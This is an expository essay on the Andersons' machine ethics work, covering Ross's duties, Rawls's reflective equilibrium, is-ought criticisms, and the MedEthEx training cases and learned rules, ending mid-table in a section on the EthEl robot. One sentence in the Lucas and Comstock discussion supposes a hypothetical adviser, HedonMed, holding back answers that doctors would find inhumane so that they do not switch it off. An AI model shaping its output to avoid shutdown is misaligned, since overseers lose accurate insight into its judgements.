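# Machine ethics built on ethicists' intuitions, and the case against it

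## Duties, intuitions and the gap between is and ought

Machine ethics is a branch of AI research concerned with making machines' own behaviour ethically acceptable. From 2004 the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson built programs that learn ethical rules from the judgements of ethicists. In this intuition-based model, the ethicists judge how far each possible action satisfies or violates each duty, and which action is better. The program then searches for a rule that fits those judgements.

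Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) describe a typical case in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*. A competent adult patient has an infection that will probably kill him. An antibiotic is almost certain to cure it, but he refuses it because his long-standing religious beliefs forbid medication. The doctor must decide whether to accept his decision or try again to change his mind.

The ethicists score both actions on three duties, from -2 for a serious violation to +2 for full satisfaction. Trying again gets +2 for preventing harm, +2 for improving the patient's life and -1 for respecting his autonomy. Accepting his decision gets -2, -2 and +2 on the same duties. The scores add up to +3 for trying again and -2 for accepting, but the ethicists judge that the doctor must accept the decision because it is fully autonomous and concerns the patient's own body. The program learns a decision principle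 from a few cases of this kind and can then apply it to cases that no ethicist has judged.

The model's main critics are John Hooker, Tae Wan Kim and Thomas Donaldson, who distrust both the ethicists' verdicts and the program's use of them. In *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018) cite experiments in which moral intuitions shift with morally irrelevant circumstances and professional ethicists' intuitions differ little from anyone else's. They also hold that no set of facts, including facts about what ethicists believe, can by itself show what anyone ought to do.

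### Ross's seven duties

The Andersons took their moral theory from W.D. Ross, an Oxford philosopher. In *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, a chapter of *The Right and the Good* (1930), Ross argued against two simpler theories. Kant held that some duties, such as keeping promises and telling the truth, allow no exceptions. G.E. Moore and Hastings Rashdall held that our only duty is to produce as much good as possible.

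Ross thought that neither Moore's theory nor Kant's matched what people believe when they reflect. If keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, and breaking it to help somebody else would produce 1,001, Moore's view requires breaking it. Ross thought that only a much bigger difference could justify that. But he also thought it plainly right to miss a trivial appointment with a friend to help accident victims, which is hard to justify on Kant's view.

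Ross's solution was the prima facie duty, an obligation that holds unless a stronger duty overrides it in a particular case. He apologised for the phrase, because "prima facie" suggests a first impression that might turn out to be false. He meant an objective feature of the act that counts for or against it. If someone rightly breaks a promise in order to help at an accident, the broken promise still counts against the act.

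Ross listed seven such duties:

- fidelity: keep promises, including the implicit promise not to lie that comes with entering a conversation
- reparation: make up for one's own wrongful acts
- gratitude: return the services that others have done
- justice: prevent or upset distributions of happiness that do not match what people merit
- beneficence: make other people's condition better
- self-improvement: make oneself better in virtue or intelligence
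- non-maleficence: do not injure others

Ross did not claim that the list was complete or final. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) explains, he later folded justice and self-improvement into beneficence, which leaves five duties. He also gave some rough weights. He held that non-maleficence is a stronger duty than beneficence, so one should not in general kill one person to keep another alive, or steal from one to give alms to another. The duties to keep promises, make reparation and show gratitude also usually outweigh the duty to promote the general good.

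### The data of ethics

Ross argued that people can know these are duties only by thinking about right and wrong. A scientist can check what people think against what they see and hear, but ethics has no equivalent check. He therefore claimed that "the moral convictions of thoughtful and well-educated people are the data of ethics". He accepted that some of these convictions are mistaken, just as some perceptions are illusions, but he thought a conviction should be rejected only when it conflicts with others that stand up better to reflection, and never merely because it conflicts with a theory.

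The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on Ross points out that he sometimes appeals to the convictions of the thoughtful and well educated and sometimes to those of the "plain man", and that he is in some trouble if the two disagree. Developers who train a program on the judgments of professional ethicists are favouring the first group.

Ross also trusted some convictions much more than others. He thought it self-evident to a mature mind, like an axiom of arithmetic, that keeping a promise is prima facie right. But he thought a person can never be certain what they should actually do in a particular situation. The answer is not self-evident, because nearly every act has considerations for and against it and consequences that nobody can trace. Nor can anyone deduce it, because no principle fixes how the considerations add up. Ross compared this to judging a poem, where a reader can list the beauties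 and defects but cannot derive from the list how good the whole poem is.

Ross offered no procedure for resolving conflicts between duties. In a passage that the lecture slides *Ross' Theory of Prima Facie Duties* reproduce, he wrote that he could see no general rules for comparing the strength of duties, except that promises, reparation and the return of services deserve a good deal of weight. Beyond that, he followed Aristotle in saying that the decision rests with perception. He thought a person's sense of duty in a particular case, formed after the fullest reflection, was "highly fallible" but the only guide available.

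This makes Ross's theory an awkward basis for the Andersons' work. Their training data are verdicts on particular cases, which he considered the least secure judgements, and they want a kind of rule he did not think anyone could write down. In their favour, they want such a rule for only one narrow dilemma at a time, and Ross said only that he could not see how to write one.

Anderson and Anderson (2009) also have a fair complaint against Ross. In *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, they imagine someone who has promised to clean out his elderly parents' gutters today. A friend rings to say that her car has broken down, and reminds him that he owes her a favour. His duties of fidelity, beneficence and gratitude now conflict. Telling him to consult his intuition will not help if he has none, may well lead him to favour the duty that suits him, and is useless for a machine.

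Anderson and colleagues go further, arguing that without a decision procedure Ross's theory can be inconsistent, since an action may be right under one duty and wrong under another. That charge is weak, because the concept of a prima facie duty was meant to allow an act to be right in one respect and wrong in another without contradiction. The charge of incompleteness is much stronger. John Rawls had already made it in 1971, when he called a theory that lists principles without a way to weigh them "half a conception". Ross's defence was that it matters more for a theory to be faithful to the facts of moral life than to be neat.

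### Four principles for medicine

For their first medical program, the Andersons replaced Ross's list with a shorter one from Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (1979). The shorter list keeps three of Ross's duties (beneficence, nonmaleficence and justice) and adds respect for autonomy, which reflects medicine's move away from paternalism, in which doctors decided for their patients.

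Autonomy is the main consideration when a patient refuses treatment. According to Anderson and colleagues, a patient's decision is fully autonomous if he understands his situation well enough, including what will probably happen without treatment, and is sufficiently free of outside and inner constraints. Outside constraints include pressure from relatives and a lack of money. Inner ones include pain, the effects of medication, irrational fears, and values that are likely to change. The ethicists consider the man's refusal of the antibiotic fully autonomous because his religious beliefs are settled and he knows that he may die. If he had refused in a passing panic, the doctor would have had a reason to try again to persuade him.

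Justice plays no part in this dilemma, which leaves three duties. The four principles also suited the project for practical reasons. Four duties are easier to handle than seven, and bioethicists agree with one another more often than ethicists in other applied fields do. But Beauchamp and Childress's theory, like Ross's, has no procedure for deciding what to do when duties conflict.

### Rawls's procedure

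The Andersons turned to an early paper by the political philosopher John Rawls to supply what was missing. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, Rawls (1951) asked whether there is a reasonable method for deciding between competing interests. His model was inductive logic, the attempt to state the rules that sensible people already follow when they weigh evidence.

Rawls's first step is to pick the judges. A competent moral judge needs normal intelligence, ordinary knowledge of the world, and the facts of the case. He looks for reasons on both sides, tries to allow for his own prejudices, and can imagine what each person stands to lose. Rawls did not require training in ethics. He also did not define competence by the principles a judge accepts, because he wanted to count it in a principle's favour that competent judges seem to follow it. That argument would be circular if judges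 had to accept the principle to count as competent.

Next he filtered the judgements. The judge must have nothing to fear or gain from the decision. He must have looked into the facts and given everyone concerned a hearing, and he must feel sure of his answer. The conflict of interests must be real, which excludes hypothetical cases. Other competent judges must decide similar cases the same way. If a third of them go one way, a third go the other and the rest cannot say, none of those judgements counts. Finally, the judge must not have reached his answer by deliberately applying an ethical principle, since such a judgement could hardly test that principle.

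Rawls then looked for what he called an explication, a set of principles that would lead any competent person who applied them to the same answers, case by case. He set four tests for such principles. They should fit the judgements, win acceptance from competent judges after open discussion, and settle cases that people currently find hard. Fourth, when a good principle conflicts with some of the judgements, people should sometimes find on reflection that the judgements were wrong.

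Twenty years later, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls named the developed method reflective equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* defines it as the mutual adjustment of principles and judgements in the light of relevant argument and theory. In the narrow version, a person fits principles to their starting judgements, making only minor changes to those judgements. In the wide version, which Rawls endorsed, the person also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories from fields such as psychology and economics, and may have to give up any starting judgement.

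Anderson and colleagues say that their method "essentially adopts" reflective equilibrium, and cite Rawls's 1951 paper, but the resemblance is looser than that suggests. Rawls asked for reasonable people as judges and excluded hypothetical dilemmas, whereas they use experts and "find or create" dilemmas. Most importantly, they revise the principle whenever it disagrees with the ethicists, but describe no step in which the ethicists revise a verdict because of the principle. This is close to the narrow version of reflective equilibrium. Rawls also remarked that there are no mechanical methods for discovering ethical principles, but the Andersons set out to build more or less such a method.

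The difference between narrow and wide reflective equilibrium matters because of an objection the philosopher Richard Brandt raised in 1979. He complained that nobody had given a reason to think that the moral beliefs people feel surest of are the credible ones. If they are not, making them consistent with principles may produce only a coherent fiction. The usual reply is that beliefs become credible by surviving argument and comparison with alternatives. That reply doesn't apply to a method that holds the verdicts fixed. Anyone using such a method needs another reason to trust the verdicts, such as the expertise of the people who supplied them.

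### Judgements and reports of judgements

In this dispute, a moral intuition is a judgement that an action is right or wrong which the person has not inferred from a principle. It need not be a gut reaction. 1000-Word Philosophy's *W.D. Ross's Ethics of "Prima Facie" Duties* (2023) explains that Ross used the word to mean a considered opinion, which does not come from a special moral sense and is not guaranteed to be true. Rawls likewise separated "intuitive" from "impulsive", because an intuitive judgement can follow a long inquiry into the facts.

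A moral judgement is different from a report that somebody holds it. "The doctor ought to accept the refusal" is a claim about what to do, while "Most bioethicists think the doctor ought to accept the refusal" is a claim about bioethicists. A survey could confirm or refute the second claim, which could be true even if all bioethicists were mistaken about what the doctor ought to do. Kim and colleagues make the same distinction between "Many people find deception to be unethical", which describes, and "Lying is unethical", which guides action.

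Ross's phrase about the data of ethics blurs this distinction, because "convictions" can mean either what people believe or the fact that they believe it. His text favours the first reading, since he says that we know some of these things to be true and builds on that knowledge. When someone types an ethicist's verdict into a program, it is less obvious whether the input is what the ethicist believes or the fact that the ethicist believes it.

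### Hume's gap and Moore's fallacy

The distinction matters because of a paragraph in David Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Hume noticed that writers on morality start with "is" statements about God or human affairs, then switch without warning to "ought" statements. He said that an "ought" expresses a new relation, so these writers should explain how it can follow from statements that are "entirely different from it". The is-ought gap is the thesis that no purely factual premises validly yield a normative conclusion.

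Pigden (2011), in *Hume on Is and Ought*, treats the gap between is and ought as a fairly modest point about logic. Logic alone cannot get from "Fritz is a bachelor" to "Fritz has no wife", because an argument of the same form would get from "Obama is a Democrat" to "Obama has no trousers". The first argument needs a further premise about what "bachelor" means. Similarly, "bioethicists agree that the doctor should accept" does not yield "the doctor should accept" without a premise such as "what bioethicists agree on in these cases is right". Adding that premise makes the argument valid, and any remaining doubt is about that premise. The later dispute is about whether the Andersons can rely on one like it.

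The logician Arthur Prior showed that the simple thesis, that no "ought" follows from an "is", is not quite true. Kim and colleagues give an example. "Few people tell the truth" implies that either not everyone is truthful or deception is ethical. But any other claim could replace the moral half of that conclusion, and the inference would still hold. Pigden repairs the thesis by saying that no *non-vacuous* "ought" follows from an "is". He adds that the gap does not show that morality is subjective or that moral judgements cannot be true.

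The term "naturalistic fallacy" originally had a different meaning. Moore introduced it in *Principia Ethica* (1903), where he held that good "cannot be defined". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* explains, he thought goodness was simple and unanalysable, and he accused people who analysed it in other terms, such as hedonists, of committing the fallacy. His open-question argument against them was that if "good" just meant "pleasant", asking whether some pleasant thing is good would be as pointless as asking whether a bachelor is unmarried, which it plainly isn't.

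Moore's claim is about definitions and Hume's is about inferences, and a person can accept either without the other. Hume himself defined virtue as whatever gives a spectator "the pleasing sentiment of approbation", which is the sort of definition Moore ruled out. Pigden calls equating the two ideas "simply a mistake", but it is common enough that PhilPapers' *The Naturalistic Fallacy* lists the Humean version as one of three things "naturalistic fallacy" has come to mean, along with a claim about moral concepts and one about moral properties.

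Kim and colleagues credit the phrase "naturalistic fallacy" to Moore but use it in the Humean sense of deriving a norm from facts alone. Moore's own charge would not apply to the Andersons, because they do not define "right" as "what ethicists approve of". Kim and colleagues therefore have to show that there is a faulty inference somewhere between the ethicists' verdicts and the machine's advice.

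## 2004 to 2006: a medical adviser that learns from ethicists' verdicts

The Andersons' first program, JEREMY, applies hedonistic act utilitarianism and does not learn from anyone's verdicts. The project's website, Machine Ethics, dates it to a 2004 workshop. According to hedonistic act utilitarianism, the right action is the one likely to produce the greatest net pleasure, counting everyone affected equally. JEREMY performs this calculation, which Jeremy Bentham described as "moral arithmetic".

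### JEREMY's arithmetic

The user describes each possible action and names the people it would affect. For each person, the user picks one of five levels of pleasure or displeasure and one of three levels of likelihood. JEREMY converts the pleasure levels to 2, 1, 0, -1 or -2 and the likelihoods to 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. It multiplies the two numbers for each person and adds up the products. The action with the highest total is the right one, and tied actions are equally right.

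Suppose a party host has to choose between loud and quiet music, and the choice affects one guest and one neighbour. Loud music is somewhat likely to please the guest a lot (2 × 0.5 = 1) and very likely to make the neighbour very unhappy (-2 × 0.8 = -1.6), for a total of -0.6. Quiet music is very likely to please the guest a little (1 × 0.8 = 0.8) and makes no difference to the neighbour, for a total of 0.8. JEREMY would recommend quiet music.

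Anderson and colleagues concluded that a machine can follow this theory at least as well as a person, given the same data. People favour themselves, overlook options and estimate when they should calculate, and an ideal program would do none of these things. JEREMY removes only arithmetic errors, since the user still chooses the options and supplies the estimates.

They gave up on utilitarianism anyway. They had set four requirements for an ethical theory: it should never call the same action both right and wrong, it should give an answer in every dilemma, people should be able to follow it, and its answers should agree with expert ethicists' intuitions. They thought utilitarianism could meet all but the last. For example, it could permit killing one unimportant person to save five important ones. In JEREMY's terms, five people who are very likely to be very happy about surviving add 8 to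 the total, and the victim can subtract no more than 1.6.

Anderson and Anderson (2011), in *A Prima Facie Duty Approach to Machine Ethics*, give a broader version of the complaint. Utilitarianism judges actions entirely by their likely future consequences, so it ignores people's rights and what they deserve for their past actions. Kant's theory covers those things, but its critics accuse it of ignoring consequences. The Andersons wanted a theory that combined the two, as Ross's list of duties does.

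So before the Andersons trained any program on ethicists' intuitions, those intuitions had already determined which moral theory it would use.

### Does this beg the question?

Lucas and Comstock (2015), in *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, argue that it does. They criticize the Andersons' claim that Ross's theory is better than its rivals because it allows for "needed exceptions". To know that an exception is needed, someone must already know that the stricter theory gives the wrong answer in that case, and the evidence for that is an intuition. Lucas and Comstock think it is an open question whether the exceptions people make in everyday life are justified. They want moral theory to answer that question, so they object to treating the exceptions as data that a theory has to fit.

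Their own proposal is satisficing hedonistic act utilitarianism. "Satisficing" means choosing something good enough instead of searching for the best. Happiness is still the only good, but an action is acceptable if it makes some people happier without making anyone unhappy. The effort of gathering information and calculating also counts.

Lucas and Comstock imagine a program called HedonMed, based on the philosopher R.M. Hare's view that people should reason as utilitarians when they have the time and the facts, and otherwise follow simple moral rules. If HedonMed couldn't finish its calculation in time, it would fall back on rules of thumb, such as taking the medicine the doctor prescribes. These rules would look a lot like Ross's duties, but Lucas and Comstock regard them as habits that happen to have worked well in a certain place and time. Once HedonMed had finished its calculation,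 the result would replace the rule.

HedonMed would give weight to a patient's autonomy because people are happier when they feel in control of their lives. It would therefore accept most refusals, but in rare cases it would override one for the patient's welfare.

Lucas and Comstock also say that their theory reaches the same verdict as the Andersons' in the case of EthEl, the Andersons' later robot, which decides when to remind an elderly patient to take her medicine and when to report a refusal. The agreement is weak evidence for Lucas and Comstock's theory, because HedonMed is imaginary and they say the technology it needs does not exist yet. They would also set its starting values from experts' judgements, so it would agree with the experts at first. They expect its answers to drift away from EthEl's as it gathers more information.

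In a note, the Andersons also decline to discuss how far a machine's decisions should agree with a patient's religious views. But the man who refuses the antibiotic does so for religious reasons, and their ethicists would let him die of a curable infection. If autonomy matters only because it makes people happy, it is hard to see why his refusal should outweigh the happiness he could have in the rest of his life.

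Their objection is stronger than their evidence. A utilitarian who distrusts intuitions has no reason to accept a test that requires agreement with them. The test is also very easy for the Andersons' side to pass, because they can always adjust their theory to fit the intuitions. In *Asimov's “Three Laws of Robotics” and Machine Metaethics*, Susan Leigh Anderson counts it as an advantage of Ross's approach that people can amend or add duties to explain experts' intuitions about particular cases.

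But Lucas and Comstock admit that they would start with intuitions too, and ask where else anyone could begin. HedonMed would even have a reason to withhold answers that doctors found wildly inhumane, because the doctors would switch it off. The remaining dispute is whether a theory, once it has enough information behind it, may overrule the intuitions it started from. Lucas and Comstock think it may, but the Andersons' method does not allow it.

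### An adviser for one dilemma

MedEthEx, which the Andersons and Chris Armen presented in 2006, deals with one question. When a competent adult rejects the treatment a health worker recommended, should the health worker accept the decision or try again to change the patient's mind?

The program only advises, and Susan Leigh Anderson gives several reasons for starting with an adviser instead of a machine that acts on its own. An adviser can serve a small group of people in a few kinds of situation, and the public will probably accept it more easily. Its users can supply facts about the case that a machine would struggle to find. When experts disagree, it can leave the decision to the user, whereas an autonomous machine would have to freeze or choose arbitrarily. She thinks the best reason is that nobody has to decide whether an adviser has moral standing, while a machine that acts on moral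 principles must be told whether its own interests count.

Anderson and colleagues built a trainer and an adviser. The trainer collects an ethicist's scores and verdict for each case and revises the decision principle to fit them. The adviser asks a health worker questions about a new case, converts the answers to scores and applies the principle. Ethicists' judgement affects the adviser too, because the designers drew on ethicists' knowledge to decide which questions to ask and how to score the answers.

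Each score on the three duties has a fixed meaning:

| Score | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Respect for autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | This action will probably prevent severe harm | This action will probably improve the patient's life significantly | The health worker does what the patient wants and believes the decision is fully autonomous |
| +1 | It will probably prevent some harm | It will probably improve the patient's life somewhat | The health worker does what the patient wants but believes the decision is not fully autonomous |
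| 0 | It will probably neither cause nor prevent harm | Neither action is likely to improve the patient's life | Not available |
| -1 | It will probably cause some harm that was preventable | The other action would probably have improved the patient's life somewhat | The health worker tries again to change the patient's mind |
| -2 | It will probably cause severe harm that was preventable | The other action would probably have improved the patient's life significantly | Not available |

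Two autonomy scores are missing because the dilemma always involves autonomy and nobody is proposing to force treatment on the patient.

Like utilitarians, the Andersons considered how intense an effect is, how long it lasts and how many people it affects. They initially combined all three into a single score, the level of satisfaction or violation. A short severe pain and a long mild one could therefore receive the same score, depending on how the scorer compares them.

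The autonomy scores also depend on what the health worker *believes* about the patient's decision. This leaves some room for the rationalising that the Andersons complained about in Ross's theory, since a doctor who wants to press the treatment can convince herself that the refusal is not fully autonomous.

The scores allow for only 18 cases (3 × 3 × 2). The treatment can prevent no harm, some harm or severe harm, it can bring no benefit, some benefit or significant benefit, and the refusal is either fully autonomous or not.

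### The four training cases

The program learned from four of the 18 cases.

The first is the antibiotic case already described, where the ethicists' answer is to accept the refusal.

In the rumour case, a patient has a virus that must run its course. A medicine could relieve some of his symptoms, but he won't take it because he has heard false rumours that it is unsafe. His decision is not fully autonomous, since it rests on false information, but the medicine would do so little good that the doctor should accept his refusal.

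In the chemotherapy case, a patient with incurable cancer refuses treatment that would give him a few more months, relatively free of pain. He has convinced himself, against clear evidence, that he doesn't have cancer. The doctor should try again to change his mind.

In the facial growth case, a patient refuses simple, safe surgery to remove a very large noncancerous growth. People have repeatedly rejected him because of it, his career and social life have suffered, and he has resigned himself to being an outcast. The doctor believes that depression explains the refusal and that surgery could transform the patient's life. Here too, the doctor should try again to change the patient's mind.

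The table lists the scores for nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy, in that order. The last column shows the duty differentials, which are the right action's scores minus the wrong action's.

| Case | Right action | Scores for trying again | Scores for accepting | Differentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic | Accept | +2, +2, -1 | -2, -2, +2 | -4, -4, +3 |
| Rumour | Accept | 0, +1, -1 | 0, -1, +1 | 0, -2, +2 |
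| Chemotherapy | Try again | +1, +1, -1 | -1, -1, +1 | +2, +2, -2 |
| Facial growth | Try again | 0, +2, -1 | 0, -2, +1 | 0, +4, -2 |

A duty's differential is positive if the duty favours the right action and negative if it favours the wrong one. In the antibiotic case, preventing harm and improving the patient's life both favour trying again as strongly as the scale allows, and only autonomy favours accepting.

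In the chemotherapy case, the ethicists seem to count the same few months of life twice, as a harm because the patient dies sooner and as a lost benefit because the patient loses the chance of a somewhat longer life. If they counted the months only as a lost benefit, the harm scores would be 0 and the case would have exactly the same scores as the rumour case. The ethicists give opposite verdicts in those two cases, so no rule learned from the scores could then fit both.

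The line between preventing harm and doing good is unclear in the other cases too. The growth has damaged the patient's career and social life, but the ethicists score its removal as a benefit and give it 0 for preventing harm. The ethicists also count relief from the virus's symptoms only as a benefit. These choices are defensible, but they are judgment calls, and they matter because the learned principle treats harm and benefit very differently. Hooker and Kim later made the ethicists' scores one of their main targets.

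### How the program finds a rule

The Andersons used inductive logic programming, which Cropper (2020), in *Inductive Logic Programming At 30*, describes as a form of machine learning that looks for a set of logical rules to generalise from examples. Concluding that all the balls in a bag are red after drawing ten red ones is the same kind of inference. Inductive logic programming represents both its data and its results as logical rules and learns relations, whereas most machine learning represents its data in tables and learns functions.

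In MedEthEx, the relation "supersedes" holds between two actions when the first is ethically preferable to the second. In the antibiotic case, accepting supersedes trying again.

The program also needs negative examples, which are pairs of actions for which the relation does not hold. The Andersons made these by swapping the two actions in each training case, which reverses the sign of every differential, so the eight training examples contain only four ethical verdicts. In the antibiotic case, "accepting supersedes trying again" is a positive example with differentials of -4, -4 and +3, and "trying again supersedes accepting" is a negative example with +4, +4 and -3.

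The program starts with the rule that every action supersedes every other, which covers all the positive examples but also all the negative ones. It then adds and tightens conditions until the rule covers every positive example and no negative ones, keeping the rule as general as it can. If a region of possible cases contains no negative example, the program treats the rule as holding there until a new case shows otherwise.

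The result was four clauses, each of which sets minimums for the three differentials. One action supersedes another if the differentials between them meet all the minimums in at least one clause.

| Learned from | Minimum for nonmaleficence | Minimum for beneficence | Minimum for autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic case | -4 | -4 | +3 |
| Rumour case | -1 | -3 | -1 |
| Chemotherapy case | +1 | -4 | -2 |
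| Facial growth case | -4 | +3 | -2 |

A differential can never be lower than -4, so a minimum of -4 imposes no condition. The antibiotic clause therefore depends only on autonomy.

### Running a new case

For example, a patient might refuse a flu jab because he has heard that it causes flu. If the jab would probably prevent some harm but not otherwise improve his life, trying again to persuade him scores +1, 0 and -1. Accepting his decision scores -1, 0 and +1, since the refusal rests on a false belief. The differentials for trying again over accepting are +2, 0 and -2.

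The antibiotic clause fails because it requires at least +3 on autonomy, and the rumour clause fails because it requires at least -1. The case satisfies the chemotherapy clause, which requires at least +1 on nonmaleficence and at least -2 on autonomy, so trying again supersedes accepting. The opposite comparison, with differentials of -2, 0 and +2, satisfies none of the clauses, so the program's advice is to try again.

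Doing the same for all 18 cases gives a simple pattern. If the refusal is fully autonomous, the answer is always to accept it. If it is not, the answer depends on what the treatment would do:

| | No benefit | Some benefit | Significant benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harm prevented | Accept | Accept (rumour case) | Try again (facial growth case) |
| Some harm prevented | Try again (flu jab) | Try again (chemotherapy case) | Try again |
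| Severe harm prevented | Try again | Try again | Try again |

Anderson and colleagues put the principle into words. A health worker should challenge a patient's decision if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either violate nonmaleficence to any degree or severely violate beneficence.

They were pleased with this result. The principle gave the right answer in the other 14 cases, and they thought it supported Ross's view that harming people is worse than failing to help them. Lucas and Comstock were less impressed by the claim that a machine had discovered a new principle, and wondered whether the machine deserved the credit, given how its makers had built it.

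There are good reasons for caution about both claims. The antibiotic verdict alone settles all nine cases with a fully autonomous refusal, which is half the total. If such a refusal should be accepted when harm and benefit both count against it as strongly as possible, it should also be accepted when they count against it less.

The support for Ross is also weaker than it looks. None of the four training cases involves a treatment that would prevent harm without bringing any benefit. The chemotherapy case involves both, so the program could have learned that trying again is justified when some harm and some benefit are at stake. It learned instead that some harm is enough by itself because, as the Andersons explain, this version of the program is designed to favour clauses that put conditions on as few duties as possible. The flu jab verdict therefore comes from a programmer's preference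 for simple rules. The ethicists' agreement with the program on cases like the flu jab supports Ross, but the training cases alone do not.

The clauses are also a problem for Lucas and Comstock's comparison with EthEl. The verdict they match is that of a robot that adds up its scores, which is a simpler program than the one the Andersons built. At first, reminding the patient scores 0, 0 and -1, while leaving her alone scores 0, 0 and +2, so the robot leaves her alone. As the danger of missing a dose grows, the scores for reminding her rise to +2, +2 and -1, until the total is high enough for a reminder. But if leaving her alone keeps its +2 for autonomy, reminding her is always 3 points behind on autonomy, and none of the learned clauses allows a gap of more than 2. Under the actual rule, she would then never get a reminder, however much harm she was risking.

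### Why not give each duty a weight?

Anderson and colleagues used logical rules instead of a much simpler method, which would give each duty a fixed weight, multiply each score by the weight of its duty and recommend the action with the higher total. They thought fixed weights were not expressive enough to capture how the duties relate to one another. They didn't know whether the duties form any order, or whether some groups of duties behave differently from others, and they wanted a method that did not assume the answers. They also liked that a program can check logical rules for consistency across all cases.

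The training cases show that the problem is real. Call the weights n for nonmaleficence, b for beneficence and a for autonomy, and assume that all three are positive. In the antibiotic case, accepting must have the higher total:

-2n - 2b + 2a > 2n + 2b - a, which simplifies to 3a > 4n + 4b.

In the chemotherapy case, trying again must have the higher total:

n + b - a > -n - b + a, which simplifies to n + b > a.

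Multiplying the chemotherapy result by 4 gives 4n + 4b > 4a. Together with the antibiotic result, that means 3a > 4a, which is impossible if a is positive, so no set of positive weights can produce both verdicts.

The ethicists treat full autonomy as decisive and partial autonomy as fairly weak, but the two are only one point apart on the scale. A weight on autonomy big enough to protect the religious patient's refusal also protects the cancer patient's denial. The four clauses avoid this problem by using a differential of +3 on autonomy as a threshold.

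However, this result depends on the scale. If accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored +8 instead of +2, weights of 2 for nonmaleficence, 1 for beneficence and 1.5 for autonomy would give the right answer in all 18 cases. The Andersons chose a scale that stops at +2, so the cases rule out fixed weights on that scale but don't show that the duties themselves can't be weighted. Researchers still pursue the idea, and *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions* (2025) uses weighted arguments to deal with conflicts between ethical principles.

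The Andersons also reject strict rankings of duties, such as Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. Under those laws, a robot must obey people unless that would harm someone, and must protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the other laws. In *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), Susan Leigh Anderson objects that a strict ranking makes the top duty absolute, whereas any duty should sometimes give way to a stronger one.

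MedEthEx comes close to having an absolute duty of its own, because a fully autonomous refusal outweighs every combination of harm and benefit that the scale can express. This priority is easier to defend in this dilemma than in others, since the decision concerns the patient's own body and the scores leave out any danger to other people. But the only alternative is to try again to persuade the patient, which the ethicists themselves score as no worse than -1, and it isn't obvious that a doctor wrongs a dying man by asking him once more whether he is sure.

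### Whose judgements were they?

The verdicts in MedEthEx came from only two sources, Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock's book *Deciding for Others* (1989) and the project's own ethicist. Anderson and colleagues say that their ethicist's views reflect a general consensus, but they describe no survey of other bioethicists to confirm this.

The team also chose the duties. Beauchamp and Childress's list is influential, but other lists are possible. The philosopher Luciano Floridi, for instance, has argued that AI ethics needs a fifth principle, "explicability". The Andersons hoped to add justice later but were not sure that bioethicists would agree about cases involving it.

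Their concern about justice reflects a restriction on the whole method. They look for dilemmas on which ethicists already agree, because the program can learn a principle only as far as the experts agree. Anderson and Anderson likewise describe the training cases as ones where experts "have clear intuitions". This is a sensible way to get consistent training data, but it means the program often agrees with ethicists partly because of how the cases were chosen. The method is much less useful when ethicists are divided, which is when a health worker might most want advice.

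It also limits what the 14 correct answers show. The Andersons judged those answers against the opinions of the same small group that had supplied the training verdicts. The test shows that four of the group's verdicts were enough to predict the other 14, which is an achievement for a learning program. It doesn't show whether other bioethicists would give the same 18 answers, or whether the answers are right.

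The Andersons mainly planned to try the learned principle on other dilemmas involving the same three duties, and to try the method on other sets of duties in fields such as law, business and journalism. That work led to EthEl and then to GenEth, a more general tool for building principles with an ethicist's help.

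## 2007 to 2018: from one dilemma to a general tool

MedEthEx advised a health worker, who was free to ignore the advice. The Andersons then used the principle MedEthEx had learned to control a machine that acts by itself. They called their design EthEl, short for "ethical eldercare robot", and its first job was to remind patients to take their medication.

Anderson and Anderson (2010), in *Robot Be Good*, describe a working version on Nao, a humanoid robot from the French company Aldebaran Robotics. To their knowledge, no earlier robot had relied on an ethical principle to decide what to do.

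### A robot that reminds patients

Nao can find a patient, bring the medication, talk to the patient and email an overseer, usually a doctor. The overseer first enters when the dose is due, how much harm missing it could do and how quickly, and how much good taking it could do and how soon the patient would lose that benefit. The robot uses these figures to update its duty scores as time passes. It reminds the patient when its principle ranks reminding above staying silent. If the patient refuses, it uses the same principle to decide whether to email the overseer.

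Suppose that missing a noon dose could do considerable harm, scored as 2, by 4 pm. If the score rises steadily, it reaches 1 at 2 pm. Under its principle, Nao challenges a patient's decision whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote the patient's welfare. Any preventable harm is therefore enough, so Nao reminds the patient at 2 pm. A medicine that only makes the patient slightly more comfortable would never lead to an email, because the loss never becomes severe.

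Nao's principle lacks MedEthEx's condition that the refusal must not be fully autonomous. Anderson and Anderson (2013) explain in a footnote to *GENETH* that a reminder system does not need such a wide range of autonomy scores, so theirs run only from -1 to +1.

Under MedEthEx's clauses, a +2 for autonomy could rule out every reminder. The narrower range prevents this, but it also removes the protection for the man who refuses an antibiotic on religious grounds. MedEthEx would accept his decision, whereas Nao would email his doctor.

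Under Nao's principle, a settled refusal can't get more respect than a careless one. The Andersons could fairly reply that the doctor can still accept the refusal, so a human makes the final decision. But they also say that notifying the overseer too soon violates a patient's autonomy.

Nao had only a few options. Anderson and Anderson (2015), in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, imagine a day's work for a more capable EthEl. A resident who is busy talking puts off taking a medicine that would make him more comfortable. The robot accepts this and fetches a book for someone else. Later, when he will soon be in a lot of pain without the medicine, the robot reminds him again. He ignores it, so it tells a nurse. The Andersons stress that the principle selects the best action at each moment rather than only forbidding bad ones. They think even staying awake is an ethical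 choice for a robot, since it uses energy and shortens the machine's life.

Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2017), in *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, give a robot six possible actions and seven duties. The robot's scores depend on ten conditions, such as a low battery or a refused dose. In one example they are:

| Action | Honour commitments | Stay ready for use | Do the patient good | Respect autonomy |
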